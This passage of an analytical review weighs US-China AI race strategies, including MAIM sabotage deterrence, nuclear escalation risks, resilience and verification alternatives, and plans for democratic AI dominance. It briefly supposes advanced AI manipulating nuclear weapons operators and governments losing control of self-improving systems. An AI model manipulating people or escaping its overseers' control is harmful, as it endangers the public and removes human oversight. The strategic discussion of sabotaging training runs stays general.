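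The line may also be hard to find. Wildeford and Delaney expect "salami slicing", in which the leading state advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. MIRI adds that a model trained to be a better programmer will probably also be better at AI research, so there may be no separate dangerous project for spies to look for. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that the first stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably already visible, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. If they are right, companies are moving towards the line gradually, as part of ordinary product development.

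Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge number of AI systems designing the next generation by themselves would be a clear enough trigger for sabotage. They add that a red line does not have to be precise to deter. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

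This example supports their point about ambiguity but creates a problem for the rest of the proposal. If a vague nuclear threat deters China from attacking the power grid, it might also deter attacks on data centres. Wildeford and Delaney use the same policy to argue this. The 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China might risk nuclear war by carrying out the kind of sabotage that MAIM requires. A blackout is also obvious, and the president can judge its severity afterwards, whereas a government using MAIM has to judge how dangerous a project is before the project has done any harm.

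Inspections would help, but MIRI thinks the argument for them is circular. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, yet they cannot target their threats well until inspections have shown them which projects are dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja see a gradual way out, in which states start with spying and imprecise threats, and fear of sabotage then gives both sides a reason to accept verification. That could work if the early mistakes are small.

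### Hundreds of targets and little time

Rehman and his colleagues also doubt that either country could carry out the threat, because hitting hundreds of AI-related targets would take nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the most advanced AI comes from a few enormous sites with fragile supply chains.

The two sides are partly counting different things. Damaging one or two sites might stop a particular training run, which is enough if a state has identified the right run and only wants a delay. To stop a whole national programme, it would have to find every place where work could resume. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and training spread across many sites to eventually make big data centres unnecessary. RAND's count would then be the relevant one, and the threat would become harder to carry out.

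The more powerful weapons carry their own risk of nuclear war. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney notes that China apparently cannot fire its long-range missiles at the United States in a way that Americans would know was non-nuclear. A conventional strike on a data centre might therefore look like the start of a nuclear war until the missiles landed. Delaney also considers nuclear explosions high above the United States. The electromagnetic pulse could damage power grids and electronics across the continent and set AI back by years. This might solve the problem of too many targets, but it would start the nuclear war that MAIM is meant to prevent.

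RAND also objects that the fastest competitor could reach superintelligence before anyone attacks and use it to block the attack. MIRI reports that some people think a recursion could move too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If it is shorter, they propose that states agree on earlier red lines with wider safety margins.

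Suppose a recursion takes six months, spies need two months to recognise it, and leaders need another month to agree on what to do. That leaves three months for sabotage. An attack that set the rival back only a few weeks would have to be repeated, and the rival would be better prepared each time. If the recursion took only two months, it would finish just as the spies recognised it.

An earlier red line would leave more time but would also flag more harmless projects. In the example with the intelligence service, suppose a looser standard catches every real attempt but raises a false alarm in 15 percent of the other years. Then only 12 percent of alarms would be real. The faster leaders expect AI to improve, the more willing they may be to risk acting on a false alarm.

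### A hair trigger compared with what?

Rehman and his colleagues warned that each government would study the other's progress with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". According to AI Frontiers, this could escalate because leaders who think their rival suspects them of being close to superintelligence will expect an attack and may attack first. The rival can anticipate this, which gives it a reason to attack even sooner.

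Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They argue that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments even if no one had proposed MAIM. They suggest that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. On this view, sabotage gives frightened governments a safer option than war.

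Resolving this disagreement depends on what governments would do without MAIM. Suppose that without it, there would be a 10 percent chance of an attack on an AI project, and 5 percent of such attacks would lead to nuclear war. The overall risk would be 0.5 percent. If MAIM's agreed rules made attacks three times as likely but cut the danger of each one to 1 percent, the overall risk would fall to 0.3 percent. If they cut the danger only to 2 percent, it would rise to 0.6 percent. MAIM therefore lowers the risk of nuclear war only if it reduces the danger of each attack by a larger factor than it increases the likelihood of attacks.

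For now, the evidence favours the critics' view that attacks on AI projects would be rare without threats of sabotage. Preventive attacks on nuclear programmes have been rare, and Mazarr sees little sign that American or Chinese officials expect a sudden strategic defeat through AI. He thinks gradual, uneven progress will discourage violence. If so, a doctrine under which the two countries prepare to attack each other's projects could create a danger that hardly exists now. Mazarr proposes restraint and resilience instead, and Frelinger and Mueller argued along similar lines at RAND in April 2026.

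Hendrycks and Khoja have a better case if leaders become convinced that a rival's superintelligence would destroy them. They expect attitudes to change as national security officials grasp what is at stake, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Governments that held this fear would be better off with agreed limits on sabotage than with none. But the limits have to be in place before the fear becomes intense, and *Against racing to AGI* points out that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. Persuading a government to take MAIM seriously means persuading it that a rival's AI could be intolerable, which is one of the beliefs that make a preventive attack attractive.

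### When only missiles are left

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the objection to MAIM that bears most directly on nuclear war. They argue that advanced AI projects will probably become much more secure, especially if governments support them and AI systems can find and fix software flaws. Better surveillance could also make covert physical sabotage harder. A rival that had relied on malware and secret agents could then threaten only missile strikes.

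They describe a state that wrongly believes its rival is training the world's most advanced AI in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun hiding its work. To keep its threat credible, the state considers firing missiles at the site, which would risk nuclear escalation over a mistake. By this point, the state has no milder way to send a warning. A few states could reach this point earlier than others, because even well-resourced governments have struggled to cause severe, targeted damage through cyberattacks.

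Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening takes a lot of time and effort and would slow down the state that attempted it. They also ask states not to overprotect their projects. According to Delaney, this could mean that people who prefer MAIM to an American race oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see more and can use cyberattacks instead of missiles.

It is hard to imagine an American government leaving its AI projects open to Chinese sabotage. Thieves could exploit the same weaknesses, and stolen models could end up with terrorists, even though *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends keeping advanced AI away from them. Leaving projects vulnerable would also contradict Burdette and Demelash's advice to disperse and harden data centres. Wildeford and Delaney describe a more confrontational version, in which the United States hardens its projects, conceals their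 progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

Hardening AI projects is expensive and slow, so cheap, mild forms of sabotage will probably remain available for some time. But governments will want protection most when they think superintelligence is near, so these options may disappear just when a rival is most frightened. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject deterrence, because racing could also lead to nuclear escalation, and they say they can't determine which is more dangerous.

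### A cyberattack comes to light

Suppose the United States is ahead and Chinese hackers secretly corrupt an American company's training run. Engineers notice that the model is learning less than it should and find the intrusion, which American intelligence agencies trace to China. The company can restore a saved version of the model, losing perhaps a few weeks. Both governments then have to decide what to do.

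| Level | American options | Chinese options |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Repair the run, improve security and say nothing | Deny responsibility and stop |
| Political | Publish the evidence, impose sanctions, or negotiate limits on AI | Explain the attack as a warning and offer to limit its own programme |
| Covert force | Sabotage Chinese training runs | Repeat the attack, cut cables or power lines, or kill researchers |
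| Open force | Strike the units responsible | Fire conventional missiles at data centres or the power grid |
| Nuclear | Threaten or order a nuclear reply | Strike AI sites with tactical nuclear weapons or cause an electromagnetic pulse |

*Possible next moves. The Chinese uses of force come from Delaney's list, and most of the other entries are illustrative.*

Hendrycks and Khoja would expect the United States to learn from the attack that China considers the project intolerable and may do worse if it continues. They would then expect the two governments to negotiate, because a slower programme with inspections on both sides would look better than an escalating conflict. Delaney thinks the United States would be more likely to accept such a deal if China also limited its own programme. If China kept racing while it sabotaged its competitor, Americans would probably see the attack as an attempt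 to win.

Abecassis reports that in MIRI's tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly. Both programmes slowed but continued, and Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which even physical strikes halted AI development. Escalation stopped at a low level in these games, but the pressure to give up superintelligence also stayed low. Abecassis acknowledges that this is a small sample.

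Wildeford and Delaney think the possibility of nuclear retaliation might have deterred China from attacking. If China attacked anyway, they would worry that Americans might mistake a genuine Chinese warning for a bluff. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument suggests that once the company had closed the gap in its defences, China would have fewer covert options the next time. Rehman and his colleagues identify no level at which the two sides could be confident that escalation would stop, because neither would know how close the other was to superintelligence.

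The discovery could also alarm officials outside AI. Rendall and his colleagues observe that an undetected cyberattack can lead a state to enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems are compromised. A detected attack could make American officials wonder whether the hackers had also entered other systems, including the networks that carry nuclear launch orders. They could not rule this out quickly, and if they raised the alert level of their nuclear forces while they checked, Chinese leaders might think the United States was preparing an attack.

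A single intrusion like this would probably end in repairs and quiet retaliation. The damage is small, the United States can reply in kind, and both governments can keep the matter secret, as Israel and Syria did after the 2007 bombing. The greater danger would come after several rounds, when better security had made further hacking useless and Chinese leaders believed they had only months left before the United States built superintelligence. They would then have to choose between accepting this and using missiles that the United States might mistake for nuclear ones.

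Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, Delaney sees a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months and, if they did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM is correct as a forecast.

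The same numbers imply a 17 percent chance that China's attacks cause a serious delay and the United States refuses to back down. In many of those cases, the United States might rebuild in better-protected sites without going to war. If one in ten of all the cases led to nuclear war, the risk by this route would be about 1.7 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja would compare that with the risk in a race without agreed limits on sabotage, but they give no figure for that second risk.

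## What alternatives to threats of attack have been proposed?

MAIM requires AI projects to stay vulnerable so that the threat to sabotage them remains believable. Most of its critics would rather make an attack less attractive. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a race leads to war only if leaders become frightened or overconfident enough to consider using force and then decide that force would help. He concentrates on that decision rather than on fear, the focus of most writing about AI and war.

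### Three ways to influence the decision

Mueller divides the options into three approaches. A government can "protect and preempt", which makes an attack look unlikely to succeed. It can "threaten and respond", which makes an attack look too costly. Or it can "reassure and reward", which makes it easier for the rival to live without attacking.

Each approach changes a different number in a frightened leader's calculation. In the earlier example, the leader rates the harm of nuclear war at 100 points and subjugation at 60, sees a 30 percent chance of subjugation, and thinks an attack would halve that chance. The attack would then prevent 9 points of expected harm, which justifies up to a 9 percent risk of nuclear war.

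| What the leader comes to believe | Highest acceptable risk of nuclear war |
|---|---|
| No change | 9% |
| Protection: an attack would remove only a fifth of the danger | 3.6% |
| Threat: non-nuclear retaliation would cost 6 points | 3% |
| The same threat, with a 50% chance that the victim identifies the attacker | 6% |
| Reassurance: the chance of subjugation is only 10% | 3% |

*Invented figures. Each row changes the original example.*

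Protection includes intercepting attacks, hiding or hardening facilities, and keeping spare capacity, perhaps in allied countries. It works without any threat or promise, but a government has to pay for most of it in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Mueller adds that protection deters only if attacking is expensive. In the example, an attack is still worth 3.6 points to a leader after protection, so the leader would still order sabotage that cost nothing and carried no risk. The "preempt" half of this approach involves destroying the rival's means of attack first, which could start the war it was meant to prevent.

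Threats are cheaper for the United States and China because both already maintain large armed forces. But threatening to damage the attacker's AI programme may not deter an attack, since a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own weaker programme to cripple the leader's. Mueller notes that governments can make retaliation more believable by placing likely targets near civilians. *Superintelligence Strategy* instead recommends putting data centres in remote places, which might make an attack easier to order.

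Reassurance matters most when a leader sees waiting as hopeless. Mueller cites Japan's leaders in 1941, who began a disastrous war because they thought the alternative was worse. The United States could offer China joint AI development, shared technology or more openness about its plans. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that governments can withdraw benefits once they have what they want, so he favours benefits that continue only as long as both sides behave well.

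### Attacks that nobody can trace

No country could bomb American data centres anonymously, but threats of retaliation work less well against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

Suppose the attack in the example is covert and carries no nuclear risk. If punishment were certain, the attacker would have to lose more than 9 points for it to deter the attack. If the victim had only a 10 percent chance of identifying the attacker, the punishment would have to take away more than 90 points, nearly as much as a nuclear war would, and nobody would believe such a threat over a corrupted training run.

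Mueller points out that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage. If the covert attack removed only 5 percent of the danger, it would be worth 0.9 points, and a punishment of just over 9 points would deter it even if the odds of identifying the attacker stayed as low. Better methods of tracing attacks would also help, and Mueller sees no drawback to them because they don't threaten anyone. Another advantage of protection is that it works even when nobody can identify the attacker.

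### AGI Rideout

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before retaliating, instead of launching on warning. Frelinger and Mueller apply this idea to AI in their Rideout strategy. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to keep progressing after an attack, and would develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as its rivals produced them. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster however the race develops and to leave American leaders as many options as possible, not to win the race or slow it down.

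Resilience gives a Chinese leader less reason to sabotage American AI projects. The countermeasures matter at least as much to an American president who learns that China is ahead, because a president who expects to neutralise a new weapon within months has less reason to attack the programme that produced it.

This works only if the countermeasures arrive in time. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned critique, objects that if AI improves itself quickly enough, riding out the transition may only postpone defeat. It also suggests that the strategy contradicts itself by doubting that spies could tell when a rival was close to AGI while relying on a new intelligence centre to spot dangerous applications of AI. This is less of a contradiction than the critique suggests, because anti-submarine drones need factories and sea trials, which spies can watch. A cyber weapon may leave no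 such signs, so Rideout is weakest against the kind of attack that Winter-Levy considers most plausible.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026), who is also at RAND, gives another reason for the loser of a race not to despair. Jackson expects AGI's benefits to build up over years and accidents to cancel some of them, so a country that manages the risks better could overtake one that started earlier. Suppose one country gets AGI two years before another and both then gain 10 points a year, but the early country loses 4 points a year to accidents and the late one loses 2. The late country catches up in total gains eight years after the first one started. This should calm the late country's leaders only if they expect their rival to leave them alone for those eight years.

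The loser could also steal the winner's technology. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States prepare to do this in case China builds AGI first. A president with a good chance of stealing AGI would have less reason to bomb it. But the paper also recommends that officials rehearse possible American action to prevent a Chinese AGI, so it does not rule out force.

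### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Michael Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, described in an essay for RAND, adds promises to resilience. He calls it Resilient Equilibrium, and it has four elements:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others.
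- The United States would learn as much as possible about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, including which abilities were advancing fastest and who was responsible for any attack.
- It would keep investing in AI so that it did not fall decisively behind.
- It would make its AI industry and the rest of society harder to cripple, through dispersed facilities, much stronger cybersecurity and plans for working through a disruption. Mazarr considers this the most important element.

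A promise not to attack AI projects mainly reassures the country that is ahead, which has the most to lose from sabotage. The country behind is more worried about what its rival will do with the finished system, and by making the promise it would give up one way of stopping that system. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises to be enough. In Patell and Guest's model, a promise of restraint is hard to make convincing, because the winner would have to lose as much by breaking it as it could gain from domination.

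The trailing country would have to rely mostly on its own strength. Mazarr wants each side to keep the ability to retaliate with "a wide range of tools", so that neither could expect to get away with an attack. China's leaders would have much less to fear from American AI if their nuclear forces remained secure. If they doubted that those forces would survive, American promises would probably not reassure them enough.

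If the United States and China both keep spending heavily to avoid falling behind, they are still racing, which is safe only if neither can pull far ahead. CNAS also advises the United States to keep its technology and resources from helping China's AI development. That may preserve an American lead, but it would make it harder for China to keep up and so feel secure.

### Does hardening reassure a rival?

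The unsigned critique of Rideout warns that Chinese leaders might interpret hardened and dispersed data centres as preparation for a breakout, meaning a sudden bid for a monopoly on AGI. Hendrycks and Khoja worry similarly about overprotected projects. Mueller thinks most resilience measures, such as building a spare power station, pose little or no threat because they cannot be used to attack anyone.

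Protection can still frighten a rival by removing its last means of stopping a project, and can even give the rival a reason to attack early. Suppose an attack this year would remove half of the danger of subjugation, but an attack next year, after the hardening is finished, would remove only a fifth. A leader who had been willing to wait might then decide to attack this year. Governments would therefore be safer hardening their facilities well before anyone thinks superintelligence is close.

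Protective measures also differ in how much they hide from a rival. Backup power, spare chips and saved copies of models help a programme recover without hiding what it is doing. Concealment, which Mueller and Mazarr both include among their options, also protects a programme, but it leaves the rival to guess at its progress. A country that wants to look defensive could disperse its data centres openly and let outsiders see roughly how much computing power it has. This would not satisfy a rival that wanted to keep the option of sabotage, and Mueller acknowledges that no government can maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that reassures rivals.

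### How gradual is AI progress?

Resilient Equilibrium depends on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields and probably over a longer period than some advocates have suggested. No single moment would then let one country dominate the rest, and he thinks leaders would see this and feel less pressure to attack. He accepts that a single profound threshold, or a mistaken belief that one was near, could change this.

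Evidence from 2026 supports part of this. In August, CNAS described AI progress as steady and argued that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might not always succeed. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter of them used AI agents at least moderately, but only one in five had mature rules for governing them. A military would presumably want much more testing before it trusted AI to plan a disarming strike.

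Participants in a January workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) noted that experts had come to expect AGI sooner. In November, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless development was deliberately and substantially slowed. If Rendall and his colleagues are right that an intelligence explosion may already be starting, small steps are less reassuring, because a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of them into one year.

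Uneven progress can also be dangerous. A disarming strike might require only exceptional hacking and good tracking of submarines and mobile launchers, and AI could gain those abilities while it was still mediocre at biology or running a factory. The danger could therefore exist even if, as Mazarr argues, neither country will face an advance in every field at once.

Mazarr's premise looks strong on how long institutions will take to use AI, but much weaker on how long AI will take to develop. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* points out that nobody can be certain of AI's exact path, so a strategy should not depend on progress being gradual. Resilience and good intelligence would be useful whether progress is gradual or sudden. The promises of restraint are more fragile, because leaders who made them when change seemed slow would be most tempted to break them if it suddenly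 sped up.

### Is speed dangerous or reassuring?

Sarah Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long period in which nobody knows how advanced a rival is, so faster progress would not necessarily alarm her. Her argument builds on the security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself frighten another that cannot tell whether those efforts are defensive. She points to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other.

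Kreps also expects AGI to help prevent war. Governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, and if they shared some assumptions and methods, their forecasts might start to agree. A leader considering an attack would then have a better idea of how the other side would respond. Test results, the scale of computing and electricity use could show roughly how far a programme had got, so she does not ask countries to reveal everything.

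Better information would not always calm a frightened leader, because a shift in power can cause war even between well-informed states. If China's leaders learned from a reliable simulation that the United States would dominate them in two years, they would lose the doubt that had kept them from attacking. Kreps also acknowledges that a country that becomes more transparent may be at a disadvantage if its rival stays secretive.

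Miles Brundage thinks the speed of the race is itself the danger, because competitors neglect safety to stay ahead. He cites policies at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that allowed each company to relax its safeguards if others did. He also notes that outside testers had days or weeks to examine new models, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months. This evidence shows that competition affects companies' behaviour, but not that it would push a government towards war.

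He proposes common standards for the most advanced AI, covering human oversight, protection against theft, and limits on the help it can give with weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors would check compliance partly by accounting for computing power. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, so if inspectors know where a country's chips are and what most of them have been doing, they can estimate how much computing is left for secret work. If 3 percent of a country's computing is unexplained and a dangerous training run would need 10 percent, the country cannot be hiding such a run. The check would fail if better algorithms cut the computing needed to 2 percent.

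Verification could reassure a frightened leader in a way that promises cannot. But Brundage would enforce the standards with export controls, sanctions, remote shutdown of chips and, in extreme cases, threats of military action by a coalition. He distinguishes such military action from an ordinary preventive attack because it would punish the violation of a clear rule. A clear rule should make mistakes less likely, but using force against a nuclear-armed violator would still risk nuclear war.

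Kreps and Brundage also assume very different timetables. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted in 2025 that computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. The case for a faster race depends on Kreps's timetable, because Brundage's would leave no long period of ambiguity to shorten. Her timetable would also give governments time to build a verification system and little reason to hurry. Openness seems useful on either timetable.

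Openness is hard to arrange because the same AI can serve civilians and soldiers, and inspections could expose commercial and military secrets. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware or watermarks. This could help a government tell a weapons programme from a commercial one, and companies might join to keep access to profitable markets. However, Vaynman and Volpe assume that neither country will gain a long lead. A country that expected a decisive advantage would have good reason to disguise its military work.

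### What could Washington and Beijing agree on?

RAND's *Reducing AI Risks* (2025), a newsletter featuring work by Michael Chase and William Marcellino on the incentives of the United States and China, notes that AGI could increase the risk of conflict but also give the two countries reasons to cooperate. Their interests coincide most clearly on dangers that threaten both, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, and conflict most over military advantage, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Cooperating against terrorists would do little to persuade Chinese leaders that American AI would never subjugate them, but it could make peace more valuable to both sides and give officials practice in working together.

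The first steps have followed this pattern. Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* reports that before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury officials said the two would discuss cooperation on "security and threats from nonstate actors". The two leaders then told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks on AI.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that a communication channel between the two governments may achieve little unless both have agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise action. Frequent turnover among senior American officials makes this harder. The channel could be most useful after an unexplained failure in a major AI project, when officials could ask questions before their government retaliated. The person answering would need to know what had happened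 and have the authority to say so.

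## What do strategies for democratic AI dominance expect a cornered nuclear rival to do?

Resilience and restraint work best if neither country pulls far ahead, but other writers want the United States and its allies to gain a commanding lead in AI and use it to settle the contest on their own terms. A nuclear-armed rival would then have to decide whether to accept those terms.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest case for democratic AI dominance in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would build the democracies' lead, made a milder case the same year in *Machines of Loving Grace* and returned to it in two 2026 essays, *The Adolescence of Technology* and *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

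### What the lead would be for

Aschenbrenner wants a lead of about two years, partly for safety. A country that far ahead could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems are rapidly improving their successors, to check that it still controlled them. A two-month lead would be too short for such a pause. He also expects the lead to protect democracies from conquest and let the United States enforce safety rules on everyone else.

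He considers a treaty between equals unrealistic because, if a few months' lead is decisive, either side could cheat in secret and win. He argues that Cold War arms control was more stable because each side kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating.

Amodei would slow China down by denying it advanced chips and the machines that make them. He thinks this could work for only a few years, which democracies could use to build AI more carefully. In 2024 he called his plan an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain military superiority through AI and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. At best, he thought, this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. By 2026 he also wanted the coalition to contain autocracies and limit their use of AI for repression.

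American officials share the goal of winning but have said much less about what would follow. In 2024, a congressional advisory commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which *Against racing to AGI* quotes, calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. In September 2026, Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. None of these statements explains what winning would mean for a rival with nuclear weapons, or what the United States would offer it.

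Much of the official argument is about domestic regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how politicians and companies use the race as a reason to remove safety rules. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that wanting a general technological lead over China does not require racing to superintelligence. A Chinese official who reads that the winner of AI wins everything may not distinguish between those two goals.

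### What happens to the rival's missiles?

Aschenbrenner compares the advantage he expects to the American-led coalition's in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. It lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI would compress decades of military research into that time.

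Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so Aschenbrenner adds that the military advantage from AI would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before it could use them. He expects swarms of tiny drones to find and sabotage the weapons, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. James Fearon's objection that nobody could test such an attack applies to both methods, and Aschenbrenner does not discuss it.

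In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei discusses military superiority over autocracies without mentioning their nuclear weapons. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he considers whether democracies could still deter a country with much better AI, and is not sure that American and allied nuclear weapons would be enough. AI might find the democracies' submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He advises nuclear-armed democracies to make their forces more secure.

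Amodei also notes in a footnote that nuclear conflict could become less stable if countries disagreed about whether deterrence still worked. He does not consider China's perspective. If the United States cannot be confident in its arsenal, China has more reason to worry about its own, which is much smaller. If the coalition succeeded, China would face the danger that Amodei wants democracies to avoid.

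*Policy on the AI Exponential* compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Its section on geopolitics does not consider what such a country might do if it had nuclear missiles.

### The offer

Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it was clear the United States would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. He wants the deal partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western projects.

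He expects China's leaders to see that negotiating is their only option, but does not say what the United States should do if they refused. He also warns that incentives to strike first would initially be "tremendous", because each side would want to disable the other's computing clusters before falling permanently behind. He sees a real chance that the race will end during a world war, but does not say whether a last-ditch attack might be nuclear.

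Amodei proposed a similar bargain in 2024. A growing coalition would isolate its worst adversaries until they were better off giving up the competition in exchange for the benefits of AI and not having to fight a stronger enemy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he describes a coalition that other countries can join if they meet its standards, including rejecting AI-powered repression. Members would keep authority over their own affairs, and the coalition would try to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments that stayed outside. He does not discuss a nuclear response from those governments when he describes the bargain in either essay.

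Aschenbrenner's terms include noninterference, whereas Amodei asks for limits on how a government uses AI to control its own people. Amodei also raises the possibility that autocracy will become unacceptable once AI is powerful enough, as feudalism did after the industrial revolution. Chinese leaders could reasonably see that as a threat to their rule, even if the coalition never planned to attack them.

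Rival states may also doubt that the coalition's public terms are its real ones. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark reports that some of the people who discuss the entente strategy privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China", and he argues that the strategy would harm American security.

### The case for bargaining from strength

The plan works only if the United States and its allies gain a large lead and keep it, China recognises the lead in time to negotiate, and Chinese leaders prefer a deal to a gamble. There is some reason to expect each of these.

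The United States and its allies control the best chips and the machines that make them. Amodei expects the critical period for building powerful AI to fall within the several years that China needs to catch up in chipmaking. If AI then speeds up AI research, a modest lead could become very large. China's leaders would then have little reason to risk annihilation over a race they had already lost, especially if the winner promised to leave them in power and make their country richer.

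The Soviet Union's collapse is also encouraging, because it shows that a nuclear power can suffer an enormous defeat without gambling on war. Its leaders lost an empire and then their state without using any of their tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. But those warheads also deterred invasion, so Soviet leaders could accept political defeat without fearing conquest. The AI lead Aschenbrenner describes would remove that protection.

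### Could the lead be won and kept?

Aschenbrenner thinks China could threaten the American lead by building power stations for huge data centres faster than the United States can and stealing whatever ideas it lacked. He called such theft trivial because security at American AI companies in 2024 was so poor. Someone could explain the most valuable research ideas in a one-hour call, so a spy would not need to copy a model.

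Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar view in *Against racing to AGI*. They cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level can stop a top-priority operation by a powerful state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. A competitor can also learn from a rival's model without breaking in, by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers.

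Abiri reports, based on figures published in 2025, that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. A lead in ordinary models can therefore shrink quickly, but these figures are weak evidence about military power. Two models may score nearly the same on a test because the test has become too easy, and a small difference in research ability could matter more than a large difference in test scores.

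It is also unclear how big a lead would have to be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. To gain a decisive advantage, the leader would then have to stay many levels ahead for long enough to turn its AI into weapons. Thefts that brought the rival back within a level or two would prevent this.

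An intelligence explosion might carry the leader through those levels before anyone could catch up. But the faster it went, the less time the leader would have to make sure it controlled its own systems, and a government that loses control of its AI has no advantage to bargain with. Aschenbrenner proposes using part of the lead for safety work. A country two years ahead that spent six months checking its systems would still be 18 months ahead, though it might have no lead left if China had stolen a model halfway through.

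A lead of several months in the best models therefore looks much easier to achieve than a lead of several years in military power. The leader could also come under pressure to act before its advantage ran out, which Burdette and Demelash consider the most likely motive for an attack. If the lead is temporary, the leader has more reason to make a generous offer soon, but the rival has a reason to stall.

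### Would China see it in time?

China's leaders will accept terms only if they believe they are losing, but that belief also gives them a motive to attack. Katzke and Futerman center their criticism on this problem. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and put their survival first. These assumptions are meant to justify an American race, but they also give China a reason to stop the American project by force.

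Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and each conflicts with the case for racing or the hope of winning safely:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it would have little reason to race, and the United States would have less need to beat it.
- The project might stay secret. They think this is probably impossible for something so large.
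- China might expect to win. But then the race would have to be close, and the United States might lose.

The argument works well against a plan that needs the advantage to be decisive and obvious. It depends on the rival being able to use force effectively, and a government that sees a danger may still lack a good way to stop it. The argument applies less to a slower contest in which China expects to lose market share but keep its nuclear deterrent.

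Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States would have to time the offer very carefully. He wants American companies to lock down their research so that China cannot steal it, but he then wants China to recognise that it has lost. A convincing demonstration might reveal how the system works or show China's leaders which weapon to fear. If the United States revealed very little, China's leaders might think it was bluffing.

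The two sides may also have too little time to agree on anything. The first American-Soviet agreements on limiting nuclear arms took two and a half years to negotiate. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months might be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. If so, American weapons would be changing faster than diplomats could write rules for them, and each new capability would weaken China's position. American officials might make an offer they thought fair and consider it foolish a few months later.

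The most dangerous period would come after China's leaders realised they were going to lose and before the United States could disarm them. They would be badly frightened, and all their missiles would still work. If the United States waited to offer an agreement until it could destroy those missiles, it would have less to fear from a refusal. But China would then have no way to enforce the agreement, and so little reason to trust it.

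### Deal or gamble

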